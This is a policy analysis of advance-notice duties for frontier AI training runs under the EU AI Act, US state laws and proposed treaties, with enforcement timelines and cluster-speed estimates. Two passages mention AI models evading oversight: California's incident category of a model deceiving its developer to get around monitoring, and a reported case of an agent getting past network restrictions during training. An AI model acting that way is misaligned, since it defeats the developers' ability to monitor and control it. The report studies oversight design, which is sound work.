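Developers state a model's purpose in separate technical documentation. Article 53 requires providers to draw up this documentation for every model they place on the market and keep it up to date. It must contain at least the information listed in Annex XI to the Act, which includes the tasks the model is intended to perform. Providers give it to the AI Office only on request.

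Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice take on further commitments. Independent experts wrote the voluntary code for the EU, which published it on 10 July 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how they assess and reduce risks, and a Model Report for each such model, which includes its expected uses. They must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send it to the AI Office within five business days. The Model Report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. Companies submit both documents, like the notice itself, through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

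For the September run, a company that had no framework and notified the Commission on 14 September would have until 12 October to finalise one and until 19 October to send it. If the company released the model in December, its Model Report would be due then. The AI Office would have known the size of the run for about three months before it received the company's account of the model's expected use. Training would have ended during those months.

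*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed none of it. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission suggests they compare their own measures with the code's, point by point, and warns them to expect more requests for information.

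The AI Office also encourages providers to cooperate with it informally during training. It may learn a model's purpose from these talks long before it sees the documents, but the guidelines don't set dates for these talks.

### Designation, questions and fines

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model. The provider's extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. In that case, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

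The Commission first has to find out about the unreported model. According to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a complaints tool and a whistleblower channel. An employee would be well placed to report a missing notice. Staff numbers may limit how far the Office can follow up such reports. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on safety, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

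Under Article 91, the Commission can require providers to hand over their documentation and any other information needed to show that they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission could therefore ask when a developer first estimated a run's compute, and demand the planning documents. Backdating the estimate would be a serious risk, because the developer would have to repeat the false date in its answer.

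If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The guidelines partly support this, since they mention requests for access throughout a model's life, which begins with pre-training. A provider could still object that an unreleased model falls under the exclusion for research and development.

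The Commission has been able to fine providers under Article 101 since 2 August 2026. A provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Because Article 101 covers negligence, a missing notice is easier to punish than it would have been under the US statute, which requires wilfulness. For example, the Commission could fine a developer that forgot to add up its training stages.

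During the first year, the Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments but could not issue fines. The duty to notify already applied, and from August 2026 the Commission could also act against providers that were still in breach.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, though accounts differ on the date. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which looks too late. By 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman on requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission repeated that number on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

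Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak links the same number of companies to questions about safety and security as well as training, so it is unclear how many received each set. Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

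The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and notes that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

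The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could have misled some recipients. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), a company may decline to answer a simple request. But according to Mondaq, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring one.

The AI Office first used its new powers to ask companies to explain models they had already trained and safeguards they already had. None of the questions in these accounts concerned a planned training run.

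Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published such a list or the number of notices it has received, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers have notified it, or whether any did so before training began.

### The US proposal and the EU duty compared

The EU deadline depends on when the developer knows how large a run will be, whereas the proposed US deadlines fell on fixed dates. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to start a single training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 1 June. Under the US proposal, it would have just missed the April deadline, and its next notice would have been due on 15 July, six weeks into the run. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission by 4 May if it knew the size of the run when it made the decision. If it could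 credibly claim to have first estimated the size on 31 May, it would have until 14 June.

| | US proposal (2024, never in force) | EU AI Act (notice required since August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planning one within six months; also acquiring a very large cluster | More than 10^25 operations in total, already used or expected, for a general-purpose model meant for the EU market |
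| Deadline | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, covering plans for the next six months | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will |
| Content | A short email listing planned activities | The estimated compute and the method of estimation; optional arguments against classification |
| Later questioning | Detailed questions from BIS after the notice, with 30 days to answer; 14 days to complete an answer or seven to clarify it | Requests for information, each with its own deadline; evaluations of the model |
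| Penalty | For wilful failure, a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both | For intentional or negligent breach, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

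## Do other laws and proposed agreements require notice before training starts?

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, three US states passed laws on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. None requires a developer to announce a particular training run. New York and Illinois come closest, and from 2027 will require large developers to have a registration on file with the state while they develop such a model. The registration identifies the company but not the run. Several proposals would intervene earlier, and the strictest, a draft treaty, would ban the largest runs.

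### California

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that many. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law would cover the company in the earlier example that split 1.2 × 10^26 operations between two stages, although that company might have escaped the federal proposal.

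A company becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts its first such run, but it does not have to tell the state about the run. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Outsiders might guess that a large run has begun when a newcomer publishes a framework, but a company that already has one can start its next run without changing it.

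The public learns a model's intended uses only when the developer releases it to others. By then, the developer must have published a report that includes those uses and any general restrictions on them. Giving outsiders access mainly for testing does not count as release, nor does using the model inside the company.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. If a company finished training a model in January and immediately began using it in its own research, the office might first learn of it in April. Even then, the company would not have to say how much compute it had used or why it had trained the model.

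The office receives reports of serious incidents sooner, within 15 days of discovery. One such incident, which could happen during training, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The office could learn of an unfinished run from such a report, but only if something had gone wrong.

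Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too soon or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives public bodies ways to check it. Reports on finished models suit that purpose because nobody can test a model before it exists. They are less useful to an official who wants to know how many large training runs are under way.

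The law does require a review that could make earlier duties possible. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider to what extent a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible". It must also consider whether outsiders could verify the answer. An advance notice requirement would need definitions that companies can apply before training, because a company can't reasonably report a run it doesn't yet know is covered.

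### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of it follows California's law, including the compute threshold and the revenue test for large developers.

Under the Assembly's version of the amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three people whom officials can contact. It does not have to describe planned training runs, their compute or their purpose,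 so the clause does not require advance notice of a run.

The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership or the reported details change. A developer that files in January 2027 and begins large runs in March and October will not have to update its statement for either run, because neither changes the developer's address or owners.

But suppose a newcomer with revenue of $2 billion starts its first run above the threshold in New York on 1 March 2027. It becomes a frontier developer that day and breaks the law unless its statement is already on file, so it would be wise to file in February. Officials who noticed the new name on the register could reasonably guess that a run was coming. They would get this hint only once per company, and if the company trained the model in another state, they might not get it until the model began operating in New York.

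The office may also be able to demand a list of planned runs. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another clause lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer would object that the legislature had already listed the contents of the statement, and that the examples in the second clause concern incidents and safety frameworks. The office probably has the better argument, because those examples are expressly not exhaustive, but no court has ruled on the question.

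Illinois has almost the same registration duty. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, a pre-signature version published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to have a current statement on file with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027 and to renew it every year.

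Both states can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement. A company that trained for 90 days before filing would owe $90,000, plus its share of the cost of running the scheme. Both laws also allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and up to $3 million for later ones, and a state attorney general could try to apply these to a missing statement. Even these penalties would be small compared with the cost of compute for a run of 10^26 operations, which would be more than $110 million by the earlier estimate.

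The table shows what the three laws require at each of the five dates a duty can be tied to. The fifth date covers both release and first internal use, which have separate rows. The table also has a row for serious incidents.

| Date | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027, engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | No filing | No filing | No filing |
| Start of training | No filing about the run | Company registration on file | Company registration on file |
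| Compute passes the threshold | No filing | No filing | No filing |
| Completion | No filing | No filing | No filing |
| Release | Public report, including intended uses | Public report, including intended uses | Public report, including intended uses |
| First internal use | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Risk summaries, normally every three months |
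| A serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, which neither of the other states requires. If the auditor finds that a company has departed materially from the rules, the audit report must describe the departure and explain the reasons for it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit report is a routine form of after-the-fact explanation, written by the auditor rather than the company.

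The auditor can examine training only as far as the law or the company's own framework covers it. In all three states, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published, so if a company promised in its framework to assess the risks of every training run before it began, that voluntary practice would become a legal duty.

Companies have an obvious reason not to do this, since a lawyer would call it prudent to promise the state no more than the statute requires. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He thinks this shows that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". The state cannot enforce a promise about training that appears only in the company's own safety policy.

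The federal government has not required notice before training starts. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) described an executive order in which Trump called for voluntary government access to models before release, without mandatory review. The order and the scheme for carrying it out, which Hess described in July, both concern the last of the five dates. Developers could decline to take part without breaking any rule.

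### Plans for earlier notice

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks under which developers would notify a federal oversight body before starting to train a frontier model. That December, Romney introduced a related bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

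In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes the most developed sequence of requirements. It starts with the duties that governments had already begun to impose and makes each one stricter over time. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of planned frontier runs. As models became more capable, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment before training. Belfield suggests a "safety case", the kind of structured argument that nuclear plant operators make to show that a plant is acceptably safe. It would cover the capabilities the company expected, the risks, its information security and its plans for testing the model.

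In time, the regulator might have to approve the run. Belfield compares this with the approval that scientists need for certain high-risk biological experiments and companies need for rocket launches. If the regulator was not satisfied that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead. A company could therefore at first file notice and start training the same day, but later it would have to finish an assessment before starting, and eventually it would have to wait for approval.

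Belfield proposes later reporting in addition to advance notice. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive continuing, anonymised reports on how operators used their chips, mainly to find unannounced runs. Regulators might eventually inspect the sites and compare their findings with the reports. They should halt runs that broke the rules, and the laboratory and the data centre could both face sanctions, depending on how much each was to blame.

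In the example of the unexplained month, inspectors working under Belfield's plan could compare the usage report with the register of notices. The report would show 10,000 busy chips, and the register would show whether a company had announced a run large enough to account for them. Inspectors would still have to deal with runs below Belfield's threshold of 10^26 operations, such as one confined to the example month, which reached only about 1.3 × 10^25.

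His strongest means of enforcement is for governments to let a company accumulate the chips for a frontier run only if it accepts oversight. This would avoid the weakness of a $1,000 daily penalty, because a company without chips can't train. But most large developers already have very large clusters, so the threat would apply mainly to their next purchases.

The main federal bills of 2026 do not focus on notice before training. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, with a draft that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers and that Politico published in October. Under both bills, outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. An evaluator might well learn of a planned run during that work, but the provisions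 Hashim compares concern evaluation and the power to block a model, not notice to an authority.

Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed either bill without a training-stage duty, developers would probably no longer have to register in New York or Illinois, and officials would lose even the hint they get from a newcomer's filing.

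Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The department would have to make a detailed case about the model's risks, which would be hard before training, when the only evidence is forecasts. After the draft drew criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws.

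Anthropic has publicly moved towards supporting requirements that apply earlier in a model's development. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's June 2026 framework, under which a government agency could block or withdraw models that outside testers found too dangerous, and developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. In November, Amodei went further and called for companies to be required to assess risks before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

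His fifth principle depends even more on early information. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under this principle the authorities could prevent a company from training or using a model whose capabilities exceeded set limits, unless its safeguards had improved to match. Officials would have to know about a run beforehand to block it in time, so a law based on this principle would need some form of advance notification, even if it didn't use that term. They would also have to judge the capabilities of a model that did not yet exist, so in practice they would rely on the developer's forecast or on tests of its previous model.

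Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The wait would begin after the compute had been used, so it would not give officials advance notice of that training run. But it would give them time to question the developer about the finished model before it was used to build the next one.

### Delay, incumbents and weak enforcement

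Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. Amodei replies that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be more careful. Belfield answers that only a few companies carry out frontier runs, each perhaps once or twice a year, and that they already plan these runs at length and check them internally. He concludes that sharing a risk assessment with the government would not be "a significant additional burden".

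That is convincing for a notice, which a company can send while it prepares the run, but less so for prior approval. If 100,000 H100s stood idle for 30 days while a regulator considered an application, the company would lose 72 million chip-hours, worth $144 million at two dollars an hour. It could reduce the loss by applying early or giving the chips other work, but it could do little if the regulator took longer than expected. A proposal for prior approval therefore needs to set a deadline for the regulator, which the BIS proposal did not do even for its questions.

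Large companies might also benefit from a strict system, because they already have lawyers and safety teams to prepare the documents, while a new competitor might have to hire them. A regulator that controlled access to chips could unintentionally protect established developers by trusting the applicants it already knew. Belfield replies that no start-up, university or open-source group could afford a frontier run anyway. He expected the cost of such a run to reach billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and he wanted the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covered only a small number of models.

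Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies but might miss dangerous models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to fall, and so wants to move eventually from compute thresholds to capability thresholds. That would make advance notice harder, because a developer knows how many chips it has booked before it knows how capable the model will be. It would also work against California's aim of letting companies tell before training whether the law covers them. A legislature could keep a compute threshold for notice and use capability tests for later duties.

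The three states use only revenue as their financial test, so a laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales would not count as a large developer in any of them. It could train a model using more than 10^26 operations in New York without registering. Anthropic's June framework, which has a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations, would cover such a company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

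Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. If the company does not act in the spirit of the exercise, he writes, outsiders can at most notice. He sees embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, as a partial answer. But he adds that companies have not given these evaluators everything that "employee-like access" would imply, partly to protect their intellectual property.

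The quality of evaluators is also in dispute. Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would set standards and require licences, which at least partly answers that objection.

A notice that gives only basic facts is harder to manipulate than a risk report. Inspectors can check a start date, a location and a number of chips against a data centre's records, but they have to argue with the company about whether a risk is "acceptable". An accurate notice may still describe a very dangerous run, however. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and Common Dreams reports that Casar wants to prohibit such systems rather than slow their development. Enforcing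 a ban would still require learning about runs in time to stop them, and the proposed international agreements address that problem in more detail than any of the American laws.

### Who would declare runs under an international agreement

A treaty can require companies to report to their own government, or governments to report to each other. In Belfield's plan, companies would continue to notify national regulators, and an International AI Agency would harmonise the national systems and monitor whether they worked. He models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would first evaluate models and develop common standards, and later try out data-centre audits and inspections.

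A company would therefore declare its run in advance to its own state, which would be the first to demand an explanation if something looked wrong. The agency would ask whether the state was enforcing its rules. Companies would not have to send their plans abroad, but the arrangement would offer little protection against a government that secretly helped a company break the rules.

Belfield's remedy is a second agreement under which states without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. This would put considerable pressure on states that depend on imports, but much less on states that can make their own chips or bought enough of them before the agreement began.

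The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It bans training above 10^24 operations and requires prior approval for runs above 10^22. The state must declare a run before training starts, regardless of who owns the chips. An inspector who is not satisfied can withhold a signature, so the state has to explain the run before it begins.

These limits would leave little time for questions after a run had started. At half their rated speed, the 10,000 H100s in the example would pass 10^22 operations in about 34 minutes and reach the ban at 10^24 in about 56 hours. If an inspector asked about an unexplained month of compute use, the breach would already have happened in the first three days. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that escapes monitoring, would need about 15 days to reach even the lower limit. By contrast, the same 10,000 chips would take almost eight months to pass the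 threshold in the three state laws, so a regulator that discovered such a run after two months could still stop it before then.

The treaty's low threshold would also burden smaller developers. A run of 10^22 operations takes about 5,600 H100 chip-hours at half the rated speed, or roughly $11,000 at two dollars an hour, which a university department could afford. Belfield's argument that only a handful of very rich companies would have to deal with the regulator does not apply to a threshold this low, and neither does his argument that the paperwork would be trivial beside the cost of training. Scher and colleagues accept a heavier burden because they want to halt progress towards superintelligence, while Belfield wants governments to supervise it.

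Other designs depend more on declarations about compute that the operator has already used. In the chip-hour accounting that Scher and Thiergart proposed, the data centre's operator declares the compute it has used, and the verifier may demand an explanation. Neither step requires the operator to state a run's purpose before it starts. A treaty could add that requirement, which would give the verifier a plan to compare with both the register and the machines' records.

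*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a different example of a rule that states might want to check, under which nobody may widely deploy a powerful model until an evaluation has found its risks to international security manageable. Under that rule, a state could finish training without telling anyone, provided that the evaluation came before wide deployment. The study describes six largely independent ways to verify such rules. One relies on security features in the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The last three can help establish purpose, because an engineer may know why a company trained a model when the chip records show only that it did.

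*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that a treaty's political prospects can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. A duty to declare runs in advance partly helps with this, because any undeclared large run is a breach, whatever its purpose. But it does not help states find such a run. If a government hides a data centre, its rivals have no machine records to compare with the register, and they cannot tell from an empty register whether the government is honest.

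## How early must notice arrive to be of use?

A duty to declare training runs in advance helps only if the notice leaves its recipient enough time to act. On a fast cluster, a developer can finish a large run before a two-week deadline expires. Anyone who knows a cluster's speed can estimate how long a run will take by rearranging the first formula that the European Commission accepts for training compute:

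time = training compute / (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

BIS wanted companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that level running at 40% of its peak (earlier examples assumed 50%) performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in 2.9 days and 10^26 in 29 days. In two weeks it completes about 4.8 × 10^25, almost five times the EU threshold.

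### The largest clusters of 2026

A cluster of that speed was about as large as any in mid-2024. Leading data centres then had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. By late 2026, Epoch AI put SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*.

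Epoch AI counts each H100 as 1,979 trillion operations a second because it assumes arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The 989 trillion used in earlier examples is the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and take twice as long to process. The table uses the slower figure, and every cluster in it achieves 40% of its peak.

| | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Compute in two weeks |
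|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, as in the unexplained month | 29 days | 293 days | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Cluster of 10^20 operations a second | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| A quarter of Colossus 2 | 26 hours | 11 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 6.4 hours | 2.7 days | 5.3 × 10^26 |

With 8-bit arithmetic, all of Colossus 2 would reach 10^26 in about 32 hours. But no developer is likely to have the whole site for one run. *SpaceX*, Heffernan's article on a trading-news site, reports that the start-up Reflection AI has rented part of it since July 2026. A quarter of the site is a more reasonable guess for one run.

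A site's power draw is a poor guide to how fast it can complete a training run. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws more power than Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Kiplinger's list gives it only 818,000 H100-equivalents, so the same run would take about a third longer there than at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it would need about 38 days to reach 10^26. A treaty organisation that learned of a run a week late could still act if the run were at Horinger, but at Colossus 2 it might already be over.

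The time available is also shrinking for runs near a threshold that lawmakers fixed years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the time the largest site needs for a fixed amount of compute will halve every seven months. The biggest runs won't necessarily get shorter, because developers tend to use bigger clusters for bigger models. In 2024, Amodei said pre-training alone could take months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

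### When the US and EU notices would arrive

Suppose a US company first plans a run on 16 April, the day after a quarterly notice was due under the BIS proposal. The run starts on 1 May, on the cluster of 10^20 operations a second, and passes 10^26 operations on 30 May, when it stops. The next notice is due on 15 July, 46 days after the run ends, so the company can meet every deadline without giving BIS any advance notice. If BIS sends its questions within a week of that notice, the answers are due by 21 August.

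The same cluster could complete about 3.1 × 10^26 operations between the April and July deadlines, enough for a run three times the threshold. Few companies could decide on such a run and begin it two weeks later, since Belfield points out that developers spend a long time planning their largest runs. His point is weaker for a company that already operates a million chips, which could reach 10^26 operations over a long weekend and would hardly need months to prepare a job of that length. A quarterly schedule that would have covered most runs in 2024 would therefore cover fewer each year.

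Under the EU rule, a run on the same cluster could also end before the notice is due. For example, a run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations might last from 1 to 14 May. If the Commission can show that the developer knew the run's size on 1 March, the notice was due 47 days before the run started. If the developer first knew on 30 April, the notice is due the day the run ends. If a court allowed the developer to count from the moment the run passed 10^25 operations, the notice would be due three days after the run ends.

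A two-week deadline that starts when a run crosses the threshold ensures notice during training only if the run continues for more than two weeks after that. On the slow cluster of 10,000 H100s, two weeks of training is another 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which a large run might well need. On the whole of Colossus 2, it is another 5.3 × 10^26.

### What the recipient needs the time for

The simplest use of a notice is to ask questions. Under the BIS timetable described earlier, the bureau needed 44 days to get and read the first answers and 72 days to get the last clarification. An authority that wants complete answers before training starts therefore needs either six to ten weeks' notice or shorter deadlines.

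Security work takes at least as long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic needed at least six weeks, primarily to improve its alignment work and the protection of its model weights. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If an inspecting body had received notice two weeks before the run and found similar weaknesses, the developer would have had to start late or train a model that it could not protect properly. The six weeks are one company's timetable for improvements it chose itself, so they give only a rough idea of what another developer would need.

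An authority may also want to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote at the end of November that they had begun work. Setting this up therefore took at most about eleven weeks with a company that had volunteered. Later runs should need less time, because the evaluators would already be there. They might hear about the next run before the authority received its notice.

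An objection is harder to prepare, even with early notice, because a model's new abilities are difficult to predict. OpenAI's models gained striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and a lower score is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those scores. He expects the next improvements to bring more new abilities but does not know what they will be.

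If the developer's own chief scientist cannot tell what a model will be able to do, an official reading a notice can't either. Before training, an objection would have to rest mainly on what is already known, such as weak security, the lack of a testing plan, or the behaviour of the developer's previous model. An authority that wants to object to the new model's abilities needs access during training, and early notice gives it time to arrange that.

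An explanation after training comes too late for some of these purposes. A developer can delete its own copy of a model but not a stolen one, and it can't easily take back the code or research ideas that the model has already contributed to its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research only partly deals with this. The company exempts alignment, security and safety work, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so staff may use the model for that work from the first day.

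Other harms can still be prevented after training. If the danger is that a publicly released model would help criminals, an authority can test the finished model and block its release. For that, it needs notice before release but perhaps not before training. The case for early notice is strongest where the danger comes from theft or use inside the company, since both can happen as soon as the model exists.

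### Plans that change

Early notice can become outdated because developers change their plans. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved its next run from November to January and then said it would postpone further if necessary. The company had also planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 during 2024, but The Decoder reported that November that Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point".

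OpenAI interrupted its training twice in two months. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training with tool use for its most capable models in late September, after an agent got past network restrictions during a training run. The Associated Press added that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI could not have given the date of that resumption in an advance notice.

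How much such changes matter depends on what the notice has to contain. If the BIS proposal had been in force, Anthropic's notice of 15 October would have covered plans for the following six months. A run that moved from November to January would have stayed within that period, so the notice would still have been accurate, though BIS might not have learned the new date until 15 January. An EU notice gives the amount of compute and need not give a start date, so a delay would not affect it. Only notices that give an exact start date become inaccurate when a run is delayed, but they are also the most useful for planning an inspection.

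Changes of plan are another argument for notice. The critic at techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody can verify the delay. The best outside evidence is the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". The critic accepts that something in the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A register with the original date and a dated amendment would have shown when the company announced each plan, but not whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November.

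A rule must not punish a developer for postponing a run. If a developer could be fined for starting later than declared, it would have a reason to start on the declared date even if its security was not ready. Drafters can avoid this by letting a developer that postpones a run simply report the new date. A developer that wants to start earlier or use much more compute would have to give fresh notice and wait the full period again, so the recipient would never have less time than the rule requires.

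### Training with no clear start

Pre-training usually has a clear start date, but reinforcement learning is harder to date because a developer can apply it in stages to an existing model, on chips already running. Pachocki notes that advances in algorithms can blur the distinction between training phases. A notice tied to the start of pre-training would miss any training the developer adds later, which can be considerable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes a "massive shift" away from 2018 to 2023, when developers made progress mainly by scaling up pre-training.

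In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published perplexity scores hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pre-training, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. He also reports a concern that changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. But if he is even roughly right, an official told only about pre-training would have missed most of what made the models more capable in those years.

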